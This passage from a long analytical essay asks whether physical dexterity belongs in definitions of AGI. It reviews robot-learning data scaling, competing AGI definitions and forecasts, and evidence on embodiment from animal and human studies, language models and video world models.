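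Others have collected data faster. In November 2025, three months after the editorial, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, growing by 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours. Reaching 100,000 years would still take about 1,700 years at 10,000 hours a week, but only about eleven if that rate doubled every year. Goldberg might not count these recordings, since he asks for robot motor commands and most of these recordings come from people. Whether they are good enough depends on how well robots perform after training on them.

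### Whether more data reliably helps

Generalist trained versions of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of this data, then gave each some further training on 16 sets of tasks. On all of them, the versions that had seen more data were better at predicting the next action. The error followed a power law:

*L(D) = (D_c / D)^α*

*L* is the prediction error, *D* is the amount of data, and *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to the results for each set of tasks. If *α* were 0.1, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7 percent, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. Under a power law, the error therefore falls steadily as data grows, but large reductions may require far more data. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving.

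One of the 16 sets involves sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace, and Generalist uses the formula to predict the error on it after a billion recorded movements. This error measures how far the predicted action is from the recorded one, so a low error does not guarantee that a robot can button a shirt. Small errors can grow over a long task, so a slight improvement in prediction might make a large difference to success or hardly any. Generalist therefore also tested real robots, with evaluators who did not know which version they were judging, and found that success rose with the amount of data. These tests are better evidence than the error curve, though they cover a much smaller range of data.

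Its successor, GEN-1, came out in April 2026. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), models without general training succeeded 19 percent of the time on average, GEN-0 64 percent and GEN-1 99 percent. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Before that, it had trained only on data from people, which suggests that Goldberg's definition of useful data is too strict. The first jump, from 19 to 64 percent, is good evidence for general training. The second is harder to interpret, because Generalist had also improved its algorithms and used more computing power. The company admits that other tasks have not reached 99 percent.

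Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model whose prediction error was still falling after eight months of training. Engineers changed the model's design during that time, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of data either. More interestingly, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no further training, the model succeeded 59 percent of the time on ten short new tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of wallets. With five minutes of demonstrations and ten small adjustments to the network, it succeeded 83 percent of the time. If general training lets robots learn each new skill from this little demonstration, they may not need recordings of everything people do.

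Variety seems to matter more than hours of training data. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of π0.7's data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on simple tasks it had never practised than when they removed a random fifth. They also found that adding clumsy demonstrations of laundry folding could make a model worse, unless each recording was labelled with its speed and quality. With those labels, the model kept improving as they added data, even though the data's average quality fell.

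This makes any estimate in years hard to trust, including Goldberg's. It also weakens the case for just counting robots, since a thousand machines that weld the same joint add very little variety.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, doubts that larger policies will be enough. It argues that their errors compound and that they have no way to recover, and it recommends systems that also plan, check results and revise their plans. The complaint about recovery seems overstated, because π∗0.6 learned from corrections and GEN-1 could regrip a washer that had slipped. The survey is more convincing when it says that no published work shows robots operating unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

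### Moving a skill to another body

If every new robot had to learn from scratch, the data gap would return with each new design. Ai and colleagues tested whether the model π0.7 could transfer laundry folding from one robot to another. They had collected most of their folding data on a small, light robot with two arms, and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 still folded shirts with the industrial arms 80 percent of the time. It also moved differently from the people who had steered the small robot. They often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, while the model gripped from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

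Ten experienced teleoperators, who had not folded shirts with those arms before either, succeeded 80.6 percent of the time. The model did almost as well as these people using the same equipment. But most of them could presumably fold a shirt almost every time with their own hands, so much of the remaining gap must come from the arms, grippers and controls. A better model alone would not close that gap, which supports the call for better hardware.

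Skills are harder to transfer between robots with less similar bodies. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that controls two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid. Each robot could do some tasks that only another robot had practised. A training method designed to find what their movements had in common helped the humanoid least, probably because it differed most from the others. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about a thousand simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots that were not included in its training. That is encouraging, but simulation already works well for skills like walking.

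The important step toward human dexterity is moving from grippers to fingers. All the robot arms in the π0.7 experiments had grippers with two parallel jaws, so the laundry result shows that a skill can transfer between arms, but not that it can transfer between hands. Generalist says GEN-1 now works with a broad range of hands and tools. However, a recording of two jaws pinching a shirt doesn't show what the other three fingers should do. A company that wants to use all five will probably have to record them, for instance with gloves like the MIT one that Brooks praised.

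## Whether physical skill counts in human-level capability

Generalist calls its goal "physical AGI". The adjective would be unnecessary if everyone agreed that AGI included manual work. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the same phrase for a system that acts effectively across tasks, environments and bodies, and keeps learning without engineers redesigning it for each task.

The term AGI on its own has usually meant something less physical. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needed human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularized the term among computer scientists, using it to mean a machine that could do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

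### Definitions that leave hands out

Morris and colleagues propose a scale called Levels of AGI, which rates systems by how well they perform across a "wide range of non-physical tasks". A Competent AGI, the second of five levels, must do most of these tasks at least as well as the median skilled adult. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with literate, fluent adults. They say that physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI".

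They give little reason for this. They note that most definitions already focus on cognitive tasks, and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind. The first point is only an appeal to custom. The second could equally be a reason to include physical tasks, because a standard that leaves out whatever machines do badly is a poor measure of whether they match people.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give a better reason for leaving out motor skills and touch. They want to test the mind itself, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They divide this into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people.

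That aim is sensible, but the paper applies it unevenly. Sight and hearing make up a fifth of the score, and one speed test measures how quickly and accurately the system moves a pointer, such as a virtual mouse. A machine can also fumble with excellent mechanical hands, in which case the fault lies in how it controls them rather than in the actuators. Gary Marcus, one of the paper's co-authors, had earlier proposed five tasks for recognising AGI, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

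The narrowest definition comes from a survey of forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This excludes physical occupations, such as plumbing, as well as the physical parts of other jobs, such as an architect's climbing around a building site.

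OpenAI's 2018 charter is harder to classify. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a machine without hands could qualify depends on how much valuable work is physical and on whether "most" refers to wages, hours or the number of different tasks. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can stop building robots without changing its definition of AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that Sam Altman published in April 2026 focus less on AGI.

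### Definitions that require them

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest, from autumn 2023. Its milestone, high-level machine intelligence, is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore only aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, so physical tasks such as buttoning shirts count. But the wording refers to machines in general, so a large collection of specialised devices could reach the milestone without any one of them being generally intelligent.

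Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, has a question about the first "general AI system". To qualify, a single system must pass a long Turing test, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a detailed model car from instructions. The testers may provide suitable robotic hardware, so the system doesn't need hands of its own, but it must be able to use the hardware.

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces this test to a 2010 article in *Fast Company*. In remarks quoted on the blog Charcoal Design, Wozniak dwells on opening the door, taking a wrong turn and "detecting what might be a coffee machine". Most of the difficulty he describes comes from being in an unfamiliar house. Pressing the button on a coffee machine takes much less dexterity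 than doing up a shirt, so a robot with clumsy fingers could pass his test.

### A formula with no place for a body

Legg had helped to write a much more abstract definition before he worked on the Levels of AGI. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turn it into a formula:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)*, summed over all environments *μ* in the set *E*

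- *π* is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
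- *K(μ)* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

This formula represents a body only as the observations and actions that an environment allows. Legg and Hutter treat both as symbols from a finite list. In one example the actions are *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*, and the mathematics doesn't specify whether *left* moves a cursor or a thumb. In an environment that simulates a hand and a shirt, the agent's actions would move the finger joints and its observations would include readings from the fingertips, so the agent would have hands while it was in that environment. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could cover people, dogs, flies, robots and "even disembodied systems such as chat-bots".

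The formula therefore doesn't penalise a machine for lacking hands, but poor control of them lowers its score in every environment that calls for it. The loss would be tiny, however. If noughts and crosses takes a program of 1,000 bits and a realistic simulation of cloth and fingers takes 1,000,000, the simulation gets 2^999,000 times less weight. A realistic simulation of a law court would count for just as little, so the formula isn't biased against manual work.

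The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that for any environment, some reference computer makes that environment dominate the total. If someone chose a computer with shirt-buttoning built in, dexterity would decide the score. Hibbard suggests choosing the computer by some rule, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. *K* also can't be computed in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

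### Scoring the mathematician

A machine that excelled only at mathematics would fall short of all these standards for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, and only 57 percent overall. The definitions differ on whether a machine would count as AGI if it beat nearly all professionals at every kind of non-physical work, at a reasonable price, but had no hands and had never learned to use any.

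| Standard | Physical tasks | Verdict on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Optional | AGI, well above the Competent level |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Left out | AGI if it can see and hear; at most 80 percent if it handles only text |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Left out | AGI, once it is on sale |
| OpenAI's charter | Not mentioned | Depends on how much valuable work is physical |
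| AI Impacts, "every task" | Included | Not there yet |
| Metaculus, general AI | A model car | Not AGI unless it can learn to use the hands provided |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Making coffee in a strange house | Fails |
| Universal intelligence | One kind of environment among many | A number, hardly lowered by clumsiness |

Nobody reading this table needs to know anything more about the machine to understand why the verdicts differ.

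### What happens to the forecasts

Forecasters ought to expect AGI later if its definition includes physical tasks, since a machine that meets that definition can also do everything non-physical. Published forecasts don't show a clear delay.

| Milestone and date of forecast | Physical tasks | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | Included | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (2023) | Included | 2116 |
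| AI Futures Project, every cognitive task (2025) | Left out | 2030 |
| Metaculus, general AI (March 2026) | A model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | Left out | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2030 figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and the Metaculus date comes from a copy of its page kept by Longterm Wiki. Comparing the 2030 forecast with the AI Impacts forecast of 2047 for every task suggests that physical work adds 17 years. Comparing the same 2047 forecast with the Forecasting Research Institute's later date suggests that physical work adds a negative number of years. The institute's experts also gave only an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That makes the chance by 2050 roughly 40 percent, so their even-odds date is after 2050.

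These groups differ in who took part, when, and how good the machine has to be, and any of those differences could affect the forecasts more than whether physical skill is included. The format of the question also matters. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the date for an even chance of machines doing every task was 34 years away when people were given a year and asked for a probability, but 17 years away when they were given a probability and asked for a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doesn't isolate physical work either, because its scenario of rapid progress combines "many cognitive and physical tasks".

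In the newest of these surveys to put two versions of a complete milestone to the same population of researchers, Grace and colleagues asked some when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. Both versions include physical work, but the answers differed by about 70 years, which is odd because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), AI Impacts' first survey, had found a similar gap. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest that people may picture physical manipulation when they think of occupations and overlook it when they think of tasks.

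This suggestion has some merit, because before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and the first three all use their hands at work. But respondents also had to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Computing and mathematics occupations were named most often, with 91 answers, followed by scientists and then healthcare, where much of the work is physical, with 56. No manual trade was in the top five categories, so respondents presumably didn't think hands were the main obstacle.

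The same survey asked about individual tasks, and researchers expected physical work to be easier for machines. They estimated that it would take 17 years before machines could wire a new house, 22 before they could prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 before they could solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was proved with Claude in November 2026, only three years after the survey. Robot companies were meanwhile testing their machines on shirts and cardboard boxes. Researchers in 2023 seem to have underestimated how much faster machines would progress at intellectual work than at manual work, so their dates are a poor guide to how much difference hands make.

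### The paralysed physicist

Those who want physical skill in the definition usually begin by pointing out how much of human life involves it. Cooks, nurses and electricians, for example, do much of their skilled work with their hands. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues against treating the exclusion of such work as neutral, because "privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice". It also describes the exclusion as puzzling, since physical tasks seem no harder to test. That seems right, because anyone can see whether a shirt is buttoned, while judging a legal argument takes an expert.

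Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this isn't general if it excludes physical tasks such as locomotion. The objection is fair, but the paper also argues that human abilities aren't general in any meaningful way, so adding physical tasks to the definition wouldn't make it general by the paper's standard.

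The argument against counting physical skill starts with a physicist who becomes paralysed from the neck down. She can no longer write on a blackboard or make coffee, but she understands physics as well as she did before, and nobody would say she had become less intelligent. Stephen Hawking did much of his work while almost completely paralysed. If losing the use of one's hands does not make a person less intelligent, a machine should not be rated lower for never having had hands.

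Psychologists have long followed similar reasoning. Legg and Hutter recount that Francis Galton's early tests measured things like reaction time and physical coordination, and that Alfred Binet replaced these in 1905 with relatively complex mental tasks. David Wechsler later added non-verbal problems because the existing tests were unfair to intelligent people who were deaf or spoke another language. An examiner who marked the physicist down because she couldn't fit a puzzle together by hand would make the same kind of mistake as one who took deafness or a different first language for a lack of intelligence.

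This is convincing as an argument about intelligence, and it gives Hendrycks and colleagues a good reason to leave out the quality of a machine's motors. It applies less clearly to a machine that has good hands but can't control them. The physicist's signals no longer reach her muscles, while the machine's signals reach its hands but are the wrong ones. A closer comparison would be someone made clumsy by a brain injury. Most people would still call that person as intelligent as before, so ordinary usage seems to support excluding physical skill even here. Moravec would reply that ordinary usage is biased, because people take for granted any skill that nearly everyone has.

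But Moore expected a gap in capability to remain even after machines had surpassed humans intellectually. The physicist is an example of such a gap. She is as clever as ever but can no longer do many things she used to do, so she needs a carer and perhaps a research assistant. Her case shows that capability depends on more than intelligence, as Moore assumed.

"Human-level" in this debate compares a machine with the range of things that people do between them. No single person covers that range: Hawking could not have fitted a kitchen, and neither could many physicists with working hands. Some people may feel that a standard which includes manual skill insults a physicist who cannot use her hands by placing her below human level, but it would do so only if someone used it to rank people.

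Definitions of AGI that require physical skill and definitions that leave it out are both coherent, so the sensible choice depends on what someone wants to know. A law firm deciding whether to hire trainees has no use for the coffee test, because the job doesn't involve physical skill of that kind. A care home would learn little from the Levels of AGI, which doesn't require physical skill. People can be misled when someone announces AGI by one definition and they draw conclusions that only the other would support, such as concluding that no jobs will be left when the definition covers only cognitive work.

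The choice of definition settles whether human-level capability includes bodily skill, the first of the four claims in Moore's remark. It doesn't settle how soon robots will have dexterous hands, how much a brilliant machine can achieve without them, or whether intelligence needs a body. Morris and colleagues make physical tasks optional, but they allow that a machine may need a body to gain the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. If so, a machine without a body could fail to reach AGI even under a definition that doesn't require physical skill.

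## What can be known of the physical world without a body

Even office work can depend on knowing how physical things behave. An architect has to judge whether a handrail will take a person's weight. A lawyer in an accident case may have to decide whether a ladder could have slipped the way a witness described. If learning such things requires a body, a machine without one will be bad at many desk jobs.

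Knowing facts about the physical world, predicting events in it, and handling objects are different abilities. A waiter may know that wet glass is slippery and predict that a particular glass is about to slide off the tray, yet still fumble it. Handling objects requires a body, or at least a borrowed one. People disagree about whether knowing and predicting also require one, and some of the evidence they cite is about handling instead.

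### Kittens in a basket

The best-known evidence that watching is not enough is still Held and Hein's carousel experiment, in which one kitten of each pair walked while the other rode in a basket. The researchers tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath one half and a drop beneath the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had ridden gave no sign of noticing the drop.

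A follow-up that Hein and colleagues published in 1970 suggests that the kittens that only rode had missed something narrower than knowledge of what a drop is. Each kitten in the follow-up saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. On the cliff, it succeeded with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. If walking had taught it a general fact about drops, it should have been able to use that fact with either eye. It seems instead to have learned how to steer by the signals from one eye, which is closer to a skill than to knowledge about drops.

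Held's experiments with people support the same conclusion. Volunteers wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked about learned to correct for the shift, while those pushed in a wheelchair did not. Volunteers who controlled the wheelchair themselves did not learn either, so they apparently had to practise the particular movement that the prisms had disrupted.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating this work. Some found that people adapted just as well when somebody else moved them or when they stayed still. In 1988 Walk and colleagues repeated the kitten experiment, but gave some of the passengers toy cars to watch racing round a track. Those kittens could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side without having walked, and so could kittens that drove a go-kart by lifting their heads. Kittens that had as much light but nothing to hold their attention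 could not. Held and Hein's passengers may therefore have failed because they stopped paying attention, a problem that a neural network trained on video does not have.

### People born without hands

When people watch somebody turn a key, their brains activate some of the motor plans they would use to turn it themselves. According to motor-simulation theories, this internal imitation is how people understand the actions they see. People born without arms have never turned a key by hand, and their motor cortex does not seem to contain an area for the missing limbs. If the theories are right, people born without arms should find other people's hand movements hard to understand.

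Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people whose arms were absent or very short. These people perceived, predicted and remembered arm movements as efficiently as everyone else, "despite some variability". Like other viewers, they also tended to see a moving arm slightly ahead of its real position, except where the position ahead would be awkward for the joints. So they had somehow learned what is uncomfortable for an arm, presumably by watching other people's.

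Vannuscorps and Caramazza later qualified this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), which compared eight people born without typical upper limbs with 27 others. In one test, an actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar, in clips that lengthened step by step from a third of a second to just over two and a half seconds. The people without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps to name the action, and the comparison group needed 4.7.

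In a harder test, viewers saw only 12 dots of light marking an actor's main joints. The seven participants with legs named a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions and 18 out of 20 leg actions. The comparison group's medians were 14 and 17. The eighth participant, who was born without arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups named more than 19 of the 20 on average.

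Experience of moving one's own arms therefore seems to help when the picture is poor. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compare this with lip-reading, which helps people follow speech when it is hard to hear but is otherwise unnecessary. If they are right, people without arms have less help in understanding what arms do, but still understand most of it.

Results are less favourable for pictures of hands. In a common test, people see a hand at some angle and decide whether it is a left or a right hand. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that people take longer when the position would be hard for their own hand to reach, which researchers took as a sign that they imagine moving it. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, gave the test to people with two hands, people who had lost a hand and people born with only one. Those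 born with one hand made more errors than either other group. The difference from amputees suggests that somebody who once had a hand keeps some of what they learned from having it, as the developmental version of the argument for bodies would predict.

All of these people still have bodies. They can move other limbs, or at least a face and trunk, and they have seen many hands at work. One of the eight had normal hands set just below the shoulders, and so may have been able to silently imitate a hand movement. The participants may also have developed unusually good vision to compensate. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* raises the same possibility about people who were born with paralysed faces but read other people's expressions well. Even so, the results show that a person can know a great deal about an action without having performed it.

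### Colour without sight

Colour is in some ways a better test than hand movements, because only one sense can detect it. A person born blind can learn the shape of a lemon by holding one, but can learn that it is yellow only from what other people say. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people born with little or no sight represented and responded to colour concepts in much the same way as sighted people. Since they could not have learned this by looking, they must have learned much of it from language.

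Xu and colleagues also describe the limits of such studies. Many test a narrow set of words, such as the names of colours or objects, and leave out verbs and abstract nouns. Blind people can also draw on touch and on sensations inside the body, which overlap with what sight provides. Someone who has never seen red but hears that it is a hot colour still knows what heat is. A machine trained only on text has no senses to draw on.

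A person blind from birth presumably does not know what yellow looks like, but can still reason that a ripe banana is more likely to be yellow than blue, or that two bananas from one bunch are probably the same colour. It is hard to think of intellectual work that would need more knowledge of colour than this, apart from work that consists of looking at colours.

### Rating flowers

Nobody can study a person who has language but has never had any senses, so psychologists have become interested in language models, which come fairly close. Xu and colleagues took 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant a word is or how large a thing it names, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through sight, touch, hearing, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five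 measured how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hand or the foot.

Xu and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, and to GPT-4 and Gemini, which were also trained on images. At first the models replied that they had no bodies and could not answer. The researchers reworded the questions to ask how much humans experience each thing, so the test measured what the models had learned about human experience.

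They then checked whether a model's ratings matched an individual person's at least as well as another person's ratings did. With four models and 18 scales, there were 72 comparisons:

| Kind of scale | Comparisons | Model did as well as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement. On touch and on hand and arm movement, its ratings matched individual people's somewhat better than people's matched each other's. This comparison favors the model, because individuals rate words rather erratically, and a model that stays close to the average will agree with most of them quite well. Still, the result shows that a model that has never touched anything can learn roughly how much touch matters to people's idea of a flower or a hammer.

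Training on images seems to have helped. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely connected with sight, and the strength of that connection accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement across scales. For Gemini and PaLM the figure was 26 percent. The benefit extended to touch, perhaps because things that look rough usually feel rough. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of images because the companies do not disclose how they trained the models. But a general improvement would not obviously have favoured sight, so images are the most likely explanation.

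All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and a later experiment makes the gap they showed look less permanent. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings. They scored how closely the model's arrangement of words by sensory and motor similarity matched the human one, with 1 a perfect match. The training raised the score from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577, so the model had not merely memorised answers for particular English words.

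The training gave the model a record of other people's bodily experience but none of its own, so defenders of embodiment could fairly say that it was copying from those who have bodies. The improvement may also be narrow, because a version trained on sensory questions in a question-and-answer format improved much less at giving ratings. Still, if people's ratings of some 2,400 words can remove most of the gap, the gap was mainly due to missing information.

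Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best had a correlation of 0.76 with people, against an estimated ceiling of about 0.87. The models did much worse when asked to list whatever came to mind for abstract words. Given "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted such answers into categories and compared how often models and people used each category for each word. The best model had a correlation of 0.38 with people, whereas two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other.

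The models listed more words that merely tend to accompany the given word than people did, and fewer feelings and inner states. Larger models did no better. The difference may reflect what the models tend to produce more than a lack of knowledge, since the same models were fairly accurate when asked how a word relates to emotion or the senses. Part of it also seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, because versions without that training were moderately closer to people.

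Ratings and word lists measure how closely a model resembles people. A machine could differ from people on both and still be right about whether a handrail will hold, so a low score for free association would not matter much to an architect's client. Both measures also test knowledge, which is separate from the ability to predict what objects will do. Models that learn from video provide better evidence about that ability.

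### A million hours of watching

Meta's model V-JEPA 2 began by watching without acting. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict what was missing. The network predicted a numerical summary of the hidden part rather than every pixel, because details such as the position of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable. This let it concentrate on things that can be predicted, such as the path of a moving object.

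The trained model could sometimes predict what people would do next. Given kitchen video that stopped one second before the next action, it made five guesses, which included the right action about 40 percent of the time, averaged over the different kinds of action, compared with about 28 percent for the best earlier system. Some of the wrong guesses were sensible, such as putting down a packet of spices when the packet contained tea. Accuracy fell when the model had to predict more than a second ahead.

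The engineers then froze this network and trained a smaller one on top of it, using less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm steered by people. The smaller network learned to use the current picture, the arm's position and a proposed movement to predict the summary of the next picture. The system learned what a movement does only at this stage.

To make the robot act, they showed it a picture of the result they wanted. The system then looked for the movement with the smallest value of

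*E(a) = ‖P(a, s, z) − g‖₁*

Here *z* is the summary of what the camera sees now, *s* is the state of the arm and gripper, *a* is a possible movement, *P* is the predicted summary after that movement, and *g* is the summary of the goal picture. The bars with the small 1 mean that the differences between each pair of numbers in the two summaries are added up, ignoring signs. If the prediction were (2, 5, 1) and the goal (2, 4, 3), *E* would be 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Each real summary contains about 360,000 numbers. The system tried 800 random movements, then 800 more like the ones predicted to come closest to the goal, and continued this way for ten rounds. It then carried out the best movement, took a new picture and started again.

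Assran and colleagues tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate more than a million recorded robot attempts and then the same collection of robot recordings that their own model had learned from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
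| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The robot did better at placing things than at merely grasping them, probably because the engineers gave it two extra pictures during the task, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so moving one cup could take nearly five minutes.

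The robot's handling is crude, but the result bears on how much must be learned through a body. Over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of movement data were enough for it to move unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room. Held and Hein's passenger kittens similarly caught up after two days of walking about in the light. In both cases, watching may have supplied most of what was needed, and a little movement connected it to the limbs. However, Assran and colleagues did not test a version without the million hours of video, so the comparison with Octo doesn't prove that the video made the difference.

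The failures show the limits of learning by watching. To lift the cup, the robot had to put one finger inside it and grip the rim, and it missed if the movement was slightly off. Predicting roughly where a gripper will end up is easier than placing it to the millimetre, and a robot cannot tell from any amount of video how hard it is squeezing.

### Worlds on a screen

If acting teaches cause and effect, as it does when a toddler pushes cups off tables, a machine without a body might still learn it by acting on a screen. ARC-AGI-3 tests something like this with a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. Ordinary people can solve all of the games.

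ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where the model could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to write. It scored 99.9 percent in a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and 96.7 percent in that set-up even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The low scores in the standard set-up were therefore mostly due to limited memory rather than a failure to understand the games.

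ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need to complete a level. On 96 percent of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who had completed the level. It also developed its own shorthand for where things were and what would move them. When it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find the way, then added others to fight and to predict where the patrols would go.

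Matthew Whiteway, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, suggests in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) that AI may struggle to generalise well without a body. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit poorly with that suggestion, since its games are deliberately unexplained. They fit better with a remark on the same page by Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London, who thought that a mind in a digital world might not need a physical body but would need goals and a world to interact with.

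The games are much simpler than a kitchen, though. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing in them is wet, heavy or fragile. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not regard Astra as AGI. A near-perfect score shows that a machine can learn how an unfamiliar world works without a body, but not that it has learned how the physical world works.

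In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 17 models control a virtual person in a simulated house and attempt tasks based on what children learn by the age of six. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.53 out of 100. On individual tasks, the highest scores by any model were 69 for choosing gifts and 54 for counting objects, but only 29 for setting a table, 12.5 for building with blocks and 8 for jigsaw puzzles.

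The models received a written list of the objects in view, with their colours and positions, and could call ready-made commands, such as one for walking to an object and picking it up. These scores therefore reflect a failure to work out what should go where, rather than clumsiness. In 2025 that was good evidence that fluent models had a weak grasp of space.

The test is now evidence about an earlier generation of models, the newest of which included GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. GPT-6 Astra has since shown on ARC-AGI-3 that a model can track objects, positions and moving obstacles over long games, and plan with them more efficiently than most people. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to how current models would handle a table and some cups. But ARC-AGI-3's flat puzzles don't include physical problems such as a suitcase lid that won't close, so success at them can't replace retesting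 current models on the chores.

### An experiment that could decide it

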